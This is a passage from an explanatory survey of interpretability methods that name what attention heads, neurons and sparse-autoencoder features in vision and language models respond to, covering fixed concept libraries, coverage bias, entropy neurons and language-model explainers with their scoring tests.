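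Later groups found smaller gains with the same method. Gentile and colleagues set the heads' contributions to zero instead of to their average, and worst-group accuracy in ViT-L rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, measured a rise from 44.5% to 61.8%. They also tried TextSpan on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal with misleading backgrounds. The head roles that had helped with two kinds of bird did not help there, and accuracy fell in all three models, by 3.6 points in ViT-L.

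Yeo and colleagues' own method needs no sentences. It uses pictures whose background conflicts with the bird to find heads that contribute more when CLIP is wrong than when it is right. It reached 74.6% on Waterbirds in ViT-L, but it also strengthens heads that help identify the bird, so the comparison with TextSpan doesn't test only how well each method finds heads. In a test on gender bias in image search, where both methods only removed heads, their scores were identical in two of the three models.

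In the same work, Yeo and colleagues distinguished two sets of heads that TextSpan's sentences may not separate. Removing the first set sharply reduced CLIP's ability to recognise the background. Removing the second affected it much less, although those heads contributed to the wrong answers about birds. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the second set links backgrounds to kinds of bird. Someone reading a list of landscape sentences would probably label both sets "location".

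### From a list of sentences to a name

TextSpan returns a ranked list of sentences, and a person decides that the list means "colours" or "location". Yeo and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of work and is often inconclusive. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT use these as examples to name the rest, in six CLIP models. The share of heads with at least three sentences that fitted the name ranged from 14.5% to 56.2% across the models. The highest figure was for a ViT-L trained on the same data as the one Gandelsman and colleagues studied.

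A follow-up, *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), used a stricter check, counting a sentence as fitting only if three language models all agreed that it did. On a sample of 100 sentences from each of three models, these verdicts agreed well with those of one of the researchers. Because ChatGPT had to name every head, it gave the name "Professions" to one whose five sentences included pizzerias, a motor race and a leg.

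Madasu and colleagues next switched off the heads whose five sentences all fitted. This usually hurt accuracy more than switching off an equal number of other heads at random. In one model, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the heads with at most one fitting sentence lowered it only to 65.4%. But in another model, switching off the inconsistent heads hurt accuracy more on a similar dataset, and in a third, switching off either kind slightly improved accuracy on photographs of pets. Heads with consistent lists therefore tend to matter more, but that isn't evidence that their names are right, because a head could also matter because its contributions are large.

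Another way to check a list is to compare it with one produced by a different procedure. Basile and colleagues used the same pool of sentences to describe only each head's first principal component, the single direction in which its output varies most. For a head that responds to letters, the result closely matched TextSpan's. For other heads the two lists differed, which suggests that those heads' roles are spread over several directions. They also found that head outputs follow increasingly curved shapes in later layers. TextSpan can only combine straight directions, so it may need many sentences to describe a head whose behaviour is simple but curved.

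### Word lists for language models

For heads in a language model, the model's own vocabulary can serve as the pool in place of image captions. The unembedding matrix, which the model uses to compute token scores, contains one vector per token. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ran matching pursuit with these vectors on the heads of the language model Mistral-7B. One head's first five tokens were all months, and another's were all nationalities. A third head's were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", a list the researchers called "Politics".

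They also started with a topic and looked for its heads. They restricted the pool to words on that topic, such as country names, and ranked every head by the share of its variance those words explained. Then they flipped the sign of the top heads' outputs. Flipping eight or more heads (eight is under 1% of the total) made Mistral-7B noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country. Its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Flipping random heads had no significant effect. The researchers also chose heads with the logit lens, an older technique that reads token scores directly from intermediate states. Flipping those heads damaged both kinds of question equally, so their effect was not specific to countries.

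The method also worked with an incomplete list of offensive words. Flipping the 32 top-ranked heads cut toxic responses to 66% of their original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Flipping random heads instead gave 113% and 95%. In LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, flipping 16 heads removed almost all colour words from image captions while keeping more than 80% of the original caption-quality score.

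These interventions are stronger evidence than variance alone, because they separately test how the heads selected by variance affect the model's output. They support the claim that a group of heads helps produce words on a topic. They don't show that this is the heads' only function, and the slower decline on other questions suggests it isn't. Basile and colleagues also warn that a noisy or incomplete word list can bias which heads rank highest.

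### Naming directions inside a head

One description per head may be too coarse. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examines an extreme case, a version of CLIP with so few heads for the concepts it learns that each head encodes several. The paper describes neuron-head pairs instead.

Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, divides an attention head into parts using its weights rather than images. It applies singular value decomposition to the matrix that determines what information the head moves. This produces pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, with a strength for each pair. SITH then describes each written direction as a mixture of about five concepts from a pool. For a head that writes colours, it can identify which direction carries red and which carries green.

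The results support some of TextSpan's labels and make others more precise. TextSpan's list for one head in the last layer begins with two letters but continues with "Serendipitous discovery", a fin and an unusual angle. In SITH's analysis of the same head, several of the strongest directions correspond to letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that research on the geometry of head outputs also found letter-reading heads in late layers, so letter recognition is one of the better-supported roles.

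On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate all 4,096 directions in the last four layers for how closely they related to backgrounds, and removed those that scored three or more out of five. Worst-group accuracy rose to 70.6%, slightly above the 68.0% they got by removing whole heads with TextSpan. Removing the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 45.1% on average.

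Choosing the concepts involves a trade-off between a close fit and a coherent list. A greedy search that optimizes only for reconstructing a direction often picks unrelated concepts, while taking the most similar concepts gives a coherent list that covers little of the direction. SITH adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen, which gives more coherent, readable lists with a fairly close fit. Because of this bonus, a coherent list is weaker evidence that the direction itself is coherent.

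The choice of pool matters here too. Gentile and colleagues compared TextSpan's 3,498 sentences with three larger pools, up to the 1.35 million entries of ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions at every list length and with all three ways of choosing concepts. Part of that advantage comes from having more candidates, but the pools also differ in content. TextSpan's pool excludes nudity and violence, so none of its sentences could have described the directions that Gentile and colleagues linked to them. When the query was an unsafe image, suppressing those directions raised the share of searches that found the matching safe caption among the top ten results only from 38.9% to 40.4%.

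## Finding out what a fixed list misses

TextSpan's pool lacks sentences about nudity and violence, which leads to coverage bias. A library's coverage is the share of the things components respond to that its entries describe. Coverage bias is the error that gaps in coverage cause, because a search for the highest score always returns some entry, even when the right one is absent. In the earlier two-number example, removing "a red image" from the pool made "a sunset" the top result.

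A fixed list reflects what its makers thought of, cared about or could measure, so its gaps aren't random. Gandelsman and colleagues added sentences about patterns they had already noticed, so colour heads got a richer vocabulary than heads whose role nobody had noticed. Gurnee and colleagues had only rough labels for topics, and they acknowledge that they left many interpretable semantic neurons uncategorised. Unigram neurons may have been the most common type they found partly because tests for single words are easy to write, while a neuron for an unlisted topic is never counted.

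A wrong entry can score well. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) examines a network trained to tell bird species apart. When the researchers probed it with labelled photographs of everyday scenes, one of the best-matching concepts was "pool table", with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.328, compared with an average of 0.052 for such strong activations. The match may be real on those photographs, but it doesn't help explain how the network distinguishes birds.

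### Reading a low best score

A low best score doesn't prove that the library lacks the right concept. The comma-style property tests showed that even an exact label can score poorly when the property is rare. A label may also be too broad or too narrow, and two measures distinguish these errors. Activation coverage is the share of a component's active area that the label covers. Detection accuracy is the share of the labelled area in which the component is active. A label that is too broad has high coverage and low accuracy. Low coverage and high accuracy suggest that the label is too narrow, or that it describes only one of several concepts the component responds to.

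Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head without a clear theme may have no coherent property, may have one that the pool doesn't describe, or may have a coherent role only in combination with other heads. Polysemantic components and components defined by their effect on the output can also score badly. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the inputs that activate the component but don't fit its best label.

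If the inputs that activate a neuron but don't fit its label resemble each other, the list probably lacks a word for them. In one network trained to recognise places, the best explanation for one neuron was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.093. The researchers displayed random images in which the neuron was active but the label did not apply, and marked the active regions. The neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which the list didn't include. When they added these concepts and repeated the search, the new entries appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose.

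If the inputs fall into several unrelated groups, the component is probably polysemantic. The list may already contain all the right concepts, but the explanations in this study could join at most three, so the search might leave out weaker ones. Allowing longer formulas is a better test in this case than adding concepts.

A component that works only jointly with others may show no pattern when studied alone. Bondielli and colleagues could recover parts of speech from 498 features together, although no single feature matched a category. Researchers often test for this by training a simple classifier on the activations of a whole group. But such classifiers can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing relevant. Wilam trained them to distinguish Python constructs from the same words in other roles, and the typical classifier using one layer's neurons was right 80% of the time on a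 network with random weights. A convincing test should therefore compare the group with random groups of the same size, and check whether removing the group damages the relevant predictions more than removing a random one does.

### Entropy neurons

For some components, their effect on the output matters more than the texts that activate them. Gurnee and colleagues found one such kind, entropy neurons, without testing for any property. Training had penalised large weights, so they guessed that neurons with large weights would be important enough to justify the penalty. Most of those they inspected were uninteresting and only responded to the marker at the start of a text. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights, which was in the last layer, wrote a large vector that seemed to do almost nothing. Its direct effect on the token scores varied less from token to token than that of any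 other neuron in the model.

The last step of the model's calculation suggests what it does:

*p* = softmax(*W* · (*x* − mean(*x*)) / √(var(*x*) + ε))

- *x* is the final list of numbers in the residual stream.
- mean(*x*) and var(*x*) are the mean and variance of those numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- *W* is the unembedding matrix, which produces one score per token.
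- softmax turns the scores into the probabilities *p*.

The neuron writes mostly in directions that *W* maps to nearly zero, but its large output still increases var(*x*). Dividing by a larger number shrinks the rest of *x*, which moves the token scores closer together.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is less certain. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

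To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The divisor grew sharply and entropy rose, while the correct next token kept nearly the same rank. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in almost the opposite direction and makes the model's predictions more certain. A smaller GPT-2 model has a similar pair. But these experiments don't prove that the model uses these neurons to control its confidence in general, and in some cases increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy.

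A description of inputs could correctly list the texts that activate such a neuron without revealing this role. As noted earlier, the tests on promoted and suppressed tokens miss it too. Gurnee and colleagues noticed the neuron because its weights were large but its effect on the tokens was small, both of which can be calculated from the weights alone.

Similar calculations can sort other neurons before anyone writes a list. The distribution of a neuron's effects on tokens has a long positive tail if the neuron promotes a few tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, and a long negative tail if it suppresses a few. In all five medium-sized copies of GPT-2, promoting neurons became more common after the middle of the network, and suppressing neurons were much more common at the very end.

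Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that effectively switch off attention heads in the next layer. A head often puts all its attention on the marker at the start of the text, and the marker adds very little to the head's output. In the median head, its contribution was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so a neuron that draws attention to the marker leaves less for the other tokens and shrinks the head's output. Removing one such neuron's contribution reduced the attention on the marker and made the head's output larger. A list of topics or grammatical properties would not include this function.

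### How much a dictionary covers

Coverage is hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of what a network's components respond to. One substitute is a benchmark of chosen concepts. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, built one from 2,400 prompts, each of which requires a concept that the prompt doesn't name. For example, one prompt is a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon".

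Gong and colleagues tested several ways of reading the unnamed concept from a model's internal state. One was Template Lens, a fixed-library method that compares the state with a stored vector for each entry. They took the entries from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and filtered them to 87,157 concepts. They ranked these by frequency and used 38,400 of them, which covered only 25.7% of the prompts.

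The match had to be exact apart from capitals, spacing and character encoding, so a synonym counted as a miss. People, places and organisations make up about 38% of the benchmark, and dictionaries tend to list few proper names. A looser match or a different source might have given a higher figure.

If entries were chosen at random, coverage would grow on average in proportion to the size of the list, so 38,400 entries would cover 44% as many prompts as the full inventory. When entries were added in order of frequency, coverage rose quickly at first and then more slowly, because the most common concepts came first. In either order, coverage cannot exceed that of the full inventory.

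A fixed library's success rate is its coverage multiplied by its success rate on the concepts it covers. On Llama-3.1-8B, Template Lens covered 25.7% of concepts and ranked a covered concept among its top ten results 77.4% of the time. Its overall success rate was therefore 19.9%, and even perfect scoring could not have raised it above 25.7%. When Gong and colleagues made sure the right concept was always available, success rose to 67.5%, so most of the failures came from missing entries.

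The concepts missing from the list were harder to recognise than those already on it, even after the group added them (67.5% accuracy against 77.4%). The same was true of all five models tested. Accuracy on the concepts a list already contains is therefore likely to overstate how well the method would do on concepts it lacks.

These figures measure coverage of the benchmark, which may differ from coverage of what the models represent. The researchers chose the benchmark's concepts, and they note that a model may complete a prompt without representing the intended concept.

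### Open vocabularies for images

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compares three ways to outline concepts in pictures: by hand, with a closed-vocabulary model limited to the concepts in its training data, and with an open-vocabulary model that accepts any list of concept names.

On 512 neurons from the place-recognition network, all three sources gave similar results. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human outlines, 0.065 with the closed vocabulary and 0.079 with the open one. These differences are small compared with the variation between neurons.

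The bird network was a harder test because the researchers had no suitable human-drawn outlines for the bird photographs, so they used the human-labelled everyday scenes instead. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in an explanation were relevant to distinguishing the network's classes. The table gives the results for the strongest activations.

| Source of outlines | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU | Relevance |
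|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on everyday scenes | 14.4% | 10.0% | 0.052 | 1.51 |
| Closed vocabulary, on birds | 67.4% | 3.3% | 0.029 | 2.59 |
| Open vocabulary, on birds | 18.8% | 13.1% | 0.077 | 4.30 |

The closed vocabulary gave explanations that were too broad, such as "bird" and "animal", which covered most of the active area but also much outside it. The open vocabulary did better, but its list came mainly from the bird dataset's own categories, such as species, colours and body parts, and the researchers refined it over several rounds. The high relevance rating is therefore stronger evidence for choosing a suitable list than for the open-vocabulary model itself.

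Even with the same list of concepts, human and model outlines could lead to different explanations. On the place-recognition network, they agreed on 86% of the concepts for the weakest activations but only 56% for the strongest. Some disagreements were between similar concepts, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern that was not on the list, and the human and model outlines led to different substitutes. Disagreement between two sets of outlines can therefore be a sign that the list is missing a concept.

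Memory limits the size of even an open vocabulary, because the image model calculates a score for every concept at every pixel and has to hold all the scores at once. For 10,000 concepts and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 2.6 billion scores, or 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. The researchers wanted to test a vocabulary of that size but in practice could not.

The method is also sensitive to gaps in the list, because the open-vocabulary image model must assign some listed concept to every pixel. Human annotators can leave an unlisted object unlabelled, but the model labels it as something else, as when it outlined vertical tanks as arcade machines. Every neuron's score for "arcade machine" then depends partly on tanks, so one gap can distort explanations of neurons unrelated to the missing object.

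Adding "background" or "other" to the list can help, depending on how the image model was trained. If a list includes both a general name and a specific one, such as "animal" and "cat", the model can assign only one of them to each cat, so the researchers recommend separate lists for different levels of detail. Visual patterns remain difficult because these models learned mainly from the names of objects and other tangible things.

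### Three remedies and their costs

A longer list would miss less, but it takes more memory and computation, and each addition tends to help less than the last. Gong and colleagues estimate that building a Template Lens library takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, plus $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for using other models. Someone studying a different model would have to compute the stored vectors again.

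A longer list also makes lucky matches more likely. The open-vocabulary researchers argue that adding concepts after inspecting a neuron is safe, because the search will discard any concept that fits worse than those already listed. This protects against a single bad suggestion, but someone who keeps adding concepts until the score rises may be fitting chance features of the test images. The final explanation therefore needs to be checked on new images.

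Another remedy is to try a different list of concepts. For one neuron in the bird network, a list of whole-bird concepts gave an explanation based on species and colours, while a list of body parts gave one based on specific parts. Each explanation left out something the other included. However, scores from different lists are hard to compare, and reporting only the best result again favours explanations that scored well by chance.

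Choosing the list by a rule makes it easier for readers to see what is missing and why. Wilam's 188 constructs, for example, come from a full inventory of 206, which contains every element of Python's grammar that appears as its own text and every public built-in name. Few subjects have such a complete inventory, however, and Wilam's method cannot discover a concept that has no name in the grammar, such as "code that is about to fail".

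Even a complete list may divide the subject differently from how the network does. Wilam grouped the constructs by how many neurons they shared. The groups matched some categories, such as built-in exceptions and warnings, but did not separate statements from expressions, a basic division in Python's grammar.

The third remedy is to train a model with room for concepts that nobody has named. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 named concepts. A second system then marked these concepts in over a trillion tokens of text. During training, Steerling learned to route its predictions through a layer containing these known concepts and unknown ones.

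Steerling's design builds on earlier models that had an unnamed channel for information a fixed set of concepts cannot capture. Training pushed the unnamed directions to be perpendicular to the named ones, so that the channel would not just duplicate the list. In Steerling, the contributions from the concept layer add up exactly to each token's score, so researchers can calculate how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

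Madsen and colleagues found that larger versions separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly and sent more of each prediction through the concept layer. The layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of comparable open models on standard benchmarks. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap does not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

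The larger drawback is that this remedy requires training a new model, so it cannot help with one that already exists. The unnamed slots also still need interpretation. If a missing concept resembles a named one, as "sunset" resembles "red", keeping the directions perpendicular may leave the unnamed slot with only the part that the named concept doesn't cover, which could be harder to recognise than the whole concept. Tags drawn from documents describe what texts are about, so they are unlikely to include anything like an entropy neuron's effect on confidence.

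### Reporting coverage

Anyone who publishes labels from a fixed library can report its coverage with little extra computation, although part of the work needs a human reader. Wilam's nine checks, most of which limit particular claims, are a useful model. A coverage report could follow these steps:

1. **Describe the list.** State where the entries came from, what the selection excluded, and whether its makers had already looked at the components.
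2. **Show every component's best score.** Include those below the threshold. For comparison, repeat the search after pairing each text's activations with the labels from a different text. Components that score no better than in this shuffled version have no demonstrated match.
3. **Report the unexplained share.** Give the average across components and the share of their total variance. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 9, of which a label explains 10%, and another has a variance of 1, of which a label explains 90%. On average, half of each neuron's variance is unexplained, but 82% of the total is.
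4. **Read a random sample of the worst-explained components.** Look at inputs from across the activation range, especially those that the best label fails to cover, and at the effect on the output. Record whether each case looks like a missing concept, several meanings, a joint role, an effect on the output or no recognisable pattern. Mixing in some well-explained components, without marking them, shows how readily the reader sees patterns.

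The sample doesn't have to be large, but the report should state its uncertainty. If 20 of 50 poorly explained neurons seem to lack a concept, the true share among such neurons could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%. When the reading suggests new entries, researchers can add them and repeat the search on new data, and they should publish the original coverage figures alongside the improved ones.

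## Having a language model write the explanation

Someone who reads the texts that a label fails to cover and thinks of the missing concept is writing an open-ended explanation by hand. A language model, the explainer, can do this for every component of a network, and a second model, the scorer, can test the explanations on other text. The explanations that the explainer can write still depend on which examples researchers give it, how they present those examples and what kind of answer they ask for.

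### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, it put the five excerpts with the highest activations in a prompt for GPT-4. (Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 texts and the top 20 instead.) The prompt listed each token followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and included a few worked examples. The average prompt was 2,338 tokens long.

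OpenAI also used GPT-4 as the simulator, which predicts a neuron's activations from the explanation. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most neurons rarely activate, so a small random sample of text may contain almost no activations. OpenAI therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes the text that activates the neuron most strongly with random text.

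Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI judged most of these neurons "not very interesting" and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average in layer 10 was 0.147 even with top-and-random sampling. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger networks. Even the best-scoring explanations did badly when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested them.

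Some of the low scores are due to GPT-4's limits rather than to the neurons. OpenAI paid contractors to write explanations for comparison, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. Scores also rose when OpenAI used more capable models to write the explanations.

The explanations were often too broad. The strongest examples can't reveal this, because a broad description fits all of them. OpenAI therefore asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation in light of the activations, which raised scores. If GPT-4 described the imaginary comma neuron as "ingredients in a list", a useful counterexample would be a list of ingredients with no commas. The neuron would not activate, which would give GPT-4 a reason to remove ingredients from the explanation.

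OpenAI also tried explaining directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons, instead of single neurons. Its program started with a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it. The program then adjusted the direction so that its real activations came closer to the ones simulated from the explanation, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. But this procedure searches for directions that are easy to explain, so a high score is no evidence that GPT-2 uses them.

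The layout of the prompt mattered too, at least for weaker explainers. Listing an activation after every token makes the text hard to read and about four times as long. Lee and colleagues instead showed GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and the prompt was less than half as long. When five of the researchers rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the layout made no significant difference.

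### Explaining millions of SAE features

OpenAI described its procedure as "quite compute intensive", and SAEs later greatly increased the number of components to explain. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper version for SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they gave 40 examples of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Each example had markers around the active tokens and listed their activations after the text. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200.

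Their main change was to draw examples from across the activation range. Explanations based only on the strongest examples tended to be concise and specific. They were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed many texts that activate it weakly. For one feature, the strongest examples produced an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range produced one that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On the detection test described below, the narrower explanation was right 74% of the time and the wider one 93%.

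Including weak activations can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and the resulting explanation had a detection score of 0.89. When the sample included weaker examples, the explainer wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.54, where guessing would score about 0.5. Across more than 500 features, including weaker examples did better on average, but the best way to choose examples evidently depends on the feature.

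Other changes mattered less. Showing the explainer more examples helped slightly, and asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive explainer, did not score much higher than Llama, and both scored about as well as a person. Explanations had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for features of an SAE with random weights.

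### One feature, three tests

Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the information in an SAE feature comes from whether it is active at all, because it is inactive on nearly every token. They therefore replaced simulation with two yes-or-no tasks. The table gives their estimated costs for scoring each feature on 100 texts with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | What the scorer receives | What it predicts | Cost per 100,000 features |
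|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and a text | The activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | The explanation and five texts | Whether each text activates the feature | $588 |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and five texts with marked tokens | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 |

The lower figure for simulation applies when the scorer predicts all the activations in one pass. This requires the scorer's probabilities for every token in its prompt, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide. Without them, the scorer has to predict one token at a time.

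Paulo and colleagues' instructions for the scorer include a feature with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The next table combines their detection and fuzzing examples. A dash means the text appears in only one task.

| Text | Does it activate the feature? | Marked words | Are the marks right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a tight end, Rob Gronkowski | Yes | "tight end" | Yes |
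| Report on a line-up with tackles and a guard | Yes | "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | Yes |
| Report on a defensive end at a media day | No | "defensive", "to the" | No |
| Month names in *The Lord of the Rings* | No | – | – |
| Rules about which videos can carry ads | No | – | – |
| Comment about offensive line coaches | – | "about", "men" | No |
| Report on running backs and a defensive end | – | "running backs", "end" | Yes |

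In the detection task, a scorer that relied on the explanation could easily get the third text wrong, because a defensive end is a football position but the correct answer is "no". It could also get the second text wrong, because tackles and guards are not tight ends. So one half of the explanation is too broad and the other is too narrow, and both kinds of error would lower the score.

Fuzzing checks whether the explanation picks out the right words. The scorer should reject the comment about coaches, even though it is about football, because the marked words "about" and "men" are not positions. The last text is harder to reconcile with the detection answers because "end" in "defensive end" counts as a correct mark there. Either the feature responds to only some mentions of defensive ends, or one of the examples contains a mistake.

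For simulation, the scorer would have to give a number for every word. Suppose that the activations on part of the Gronkowski report were as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.87 rather than 1 because the prediction treats "tight" and "end" alike and gives the team's name a small activation. Detection and fuzzing would miss the difference between 4 and 10, because both tasks only test whether the feature is active. Correlation ignores overall scale, so halving every prediction would still give 0.87.

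Fuzzing measures different things depending on how researchers produce the incorrect marks. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described a version in which all the texts activate the feature. It draws seven texts from each tenth of the activation range and marks five correctly and two incorrectly. The scorer therefore has to know which words matter within a relevant text. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of neurons and features, describes a version that marks random tokens in texts that don't activate the feature. A scorer can often reject those from the topic alone. Fuzzing scores are therefore comparable only if the incorrect examples come from the same procedure.

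### Describing what a feature does to the output

All of these explanations start from texts that activate the component, but some features are easier to explain from the words they promote. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, which happens in many kinds of context, so an explainer working from those contexts would have to infer what the model was about to write. The input-based explanation had a detection score of only 0.6.

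Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose comparison of input-based and output-based descriptions came up earlier, obtained the output-based ones in two ways:

- **Vocabulary projection** is nearly the same calculation that Gurnee and colleagues used to find neurons that promote years. It gives a score for every token, and the explainer receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest.
- **Token change** runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, first normally and then with the feature fixed at a high activation. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

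Vocabulary projection needs only one matrix multiplication and no collection of texts. Like the earlier calculation, however, it captures only the feature's direct effect on the tokens. Token change runs the whole model, so it also captures effects that pass through later layers.

One way to combine a feature's input and output is to give the explainer both the activating texts and the promoted tokens. Another is to place separate descriptions of the input and output side by side. Asking a language model to merge the separate descriptions into one summary did worse. A feature that responds to one thing and promotes another may need two sentences, and a summary can lose the distinction.

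Output-based descriptions can also help with features that seem never to activate, since an explainer that relies on activating examples has none to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find texts that activate features of Gemma 2 SAEs for which nobody had found an activating input.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether output-based explanations work for features that input-based ones fail to explain. They strengthened a feature while the model generated text, then measured how much that text raised the probability a scorer assigned to the explanation. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. The relationship was weak, so output-based explanations account for some of the features that look uninterpretable from their inputs, but probably not most.

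### Training the explainer

The explainers described so far are general-purpose models that receive example texts in a prompt. More recent explainers are trained for the task, and some receive the component's direction instead of texts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of example explanations. A model trained to explain its own features generally did better than a different, even much more capable, model trained to explain the same features. An explainer may therefore benefit from having the same internal representations as the network it describes.

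He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start with a version of the same model that contains the features. The prompt contains a placeholder word, and after the model's second layer the program adds the feature's direction to the placeholder's internal state:

*h′* = *h* + (‖*h*‖ / ‖*v*‖) · *v*

- *h* is the state at the placeholder, and *h′* is the state after the change.
- *v* is the feature's direction.
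- ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, so the fraction makes the added part as long as *h*.

The training then has three stages:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce existing explanations from Neuronpedia.
2. For new features, it writes several candidate explanations. Another language model writes texts to fit each one, and the program records the highest activation that any of those texts produces. The explainer then learns to prefer the candidate with the highest activation to a plausible one with a clearly lower activation.
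3. The improved explainer writes new candidates, and the comparison and training are repeated.

For example, one feature's explanation after the first stage was about naval ships and their specifications, and texts written from it never activated the feature. After the second stage, the explanation mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ships, and 80% of the texts activated the feature. The final explanation added commissioning, cancellation and the Royal Navy, and all of the texts activated the feature.

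He and colleagues compared the results with explanations on Neuronpedia written by general-purpose models. The table shows results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from the explanation activate the feature. The input and output scores come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
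| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers tested, across three models. However, generative accuracy closely resembles the reward SAEExplainer was trained on, so the output score is more independent evidence. SAEExplainer had the highest output score in five of the six layers.

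One weakness of the reward is that it depends on the single highest activation, so an explanation that names one strong trigger can score as well as one that covers everything the feature responds to. For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5's explanation was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and a text written from it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's explanation was about film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.4. That text is good evidence that "Hates" matters, but testing whether the film titles matter too would require a sentence that uses the word without naming a film.

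In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an explainer without example explanations of components. The explainer describes the model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single feature. One language model turns the state into text, and another tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt state closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method, which uses ordinary English in place of a list of features, with SAEs, in which the features come first and the labels later.

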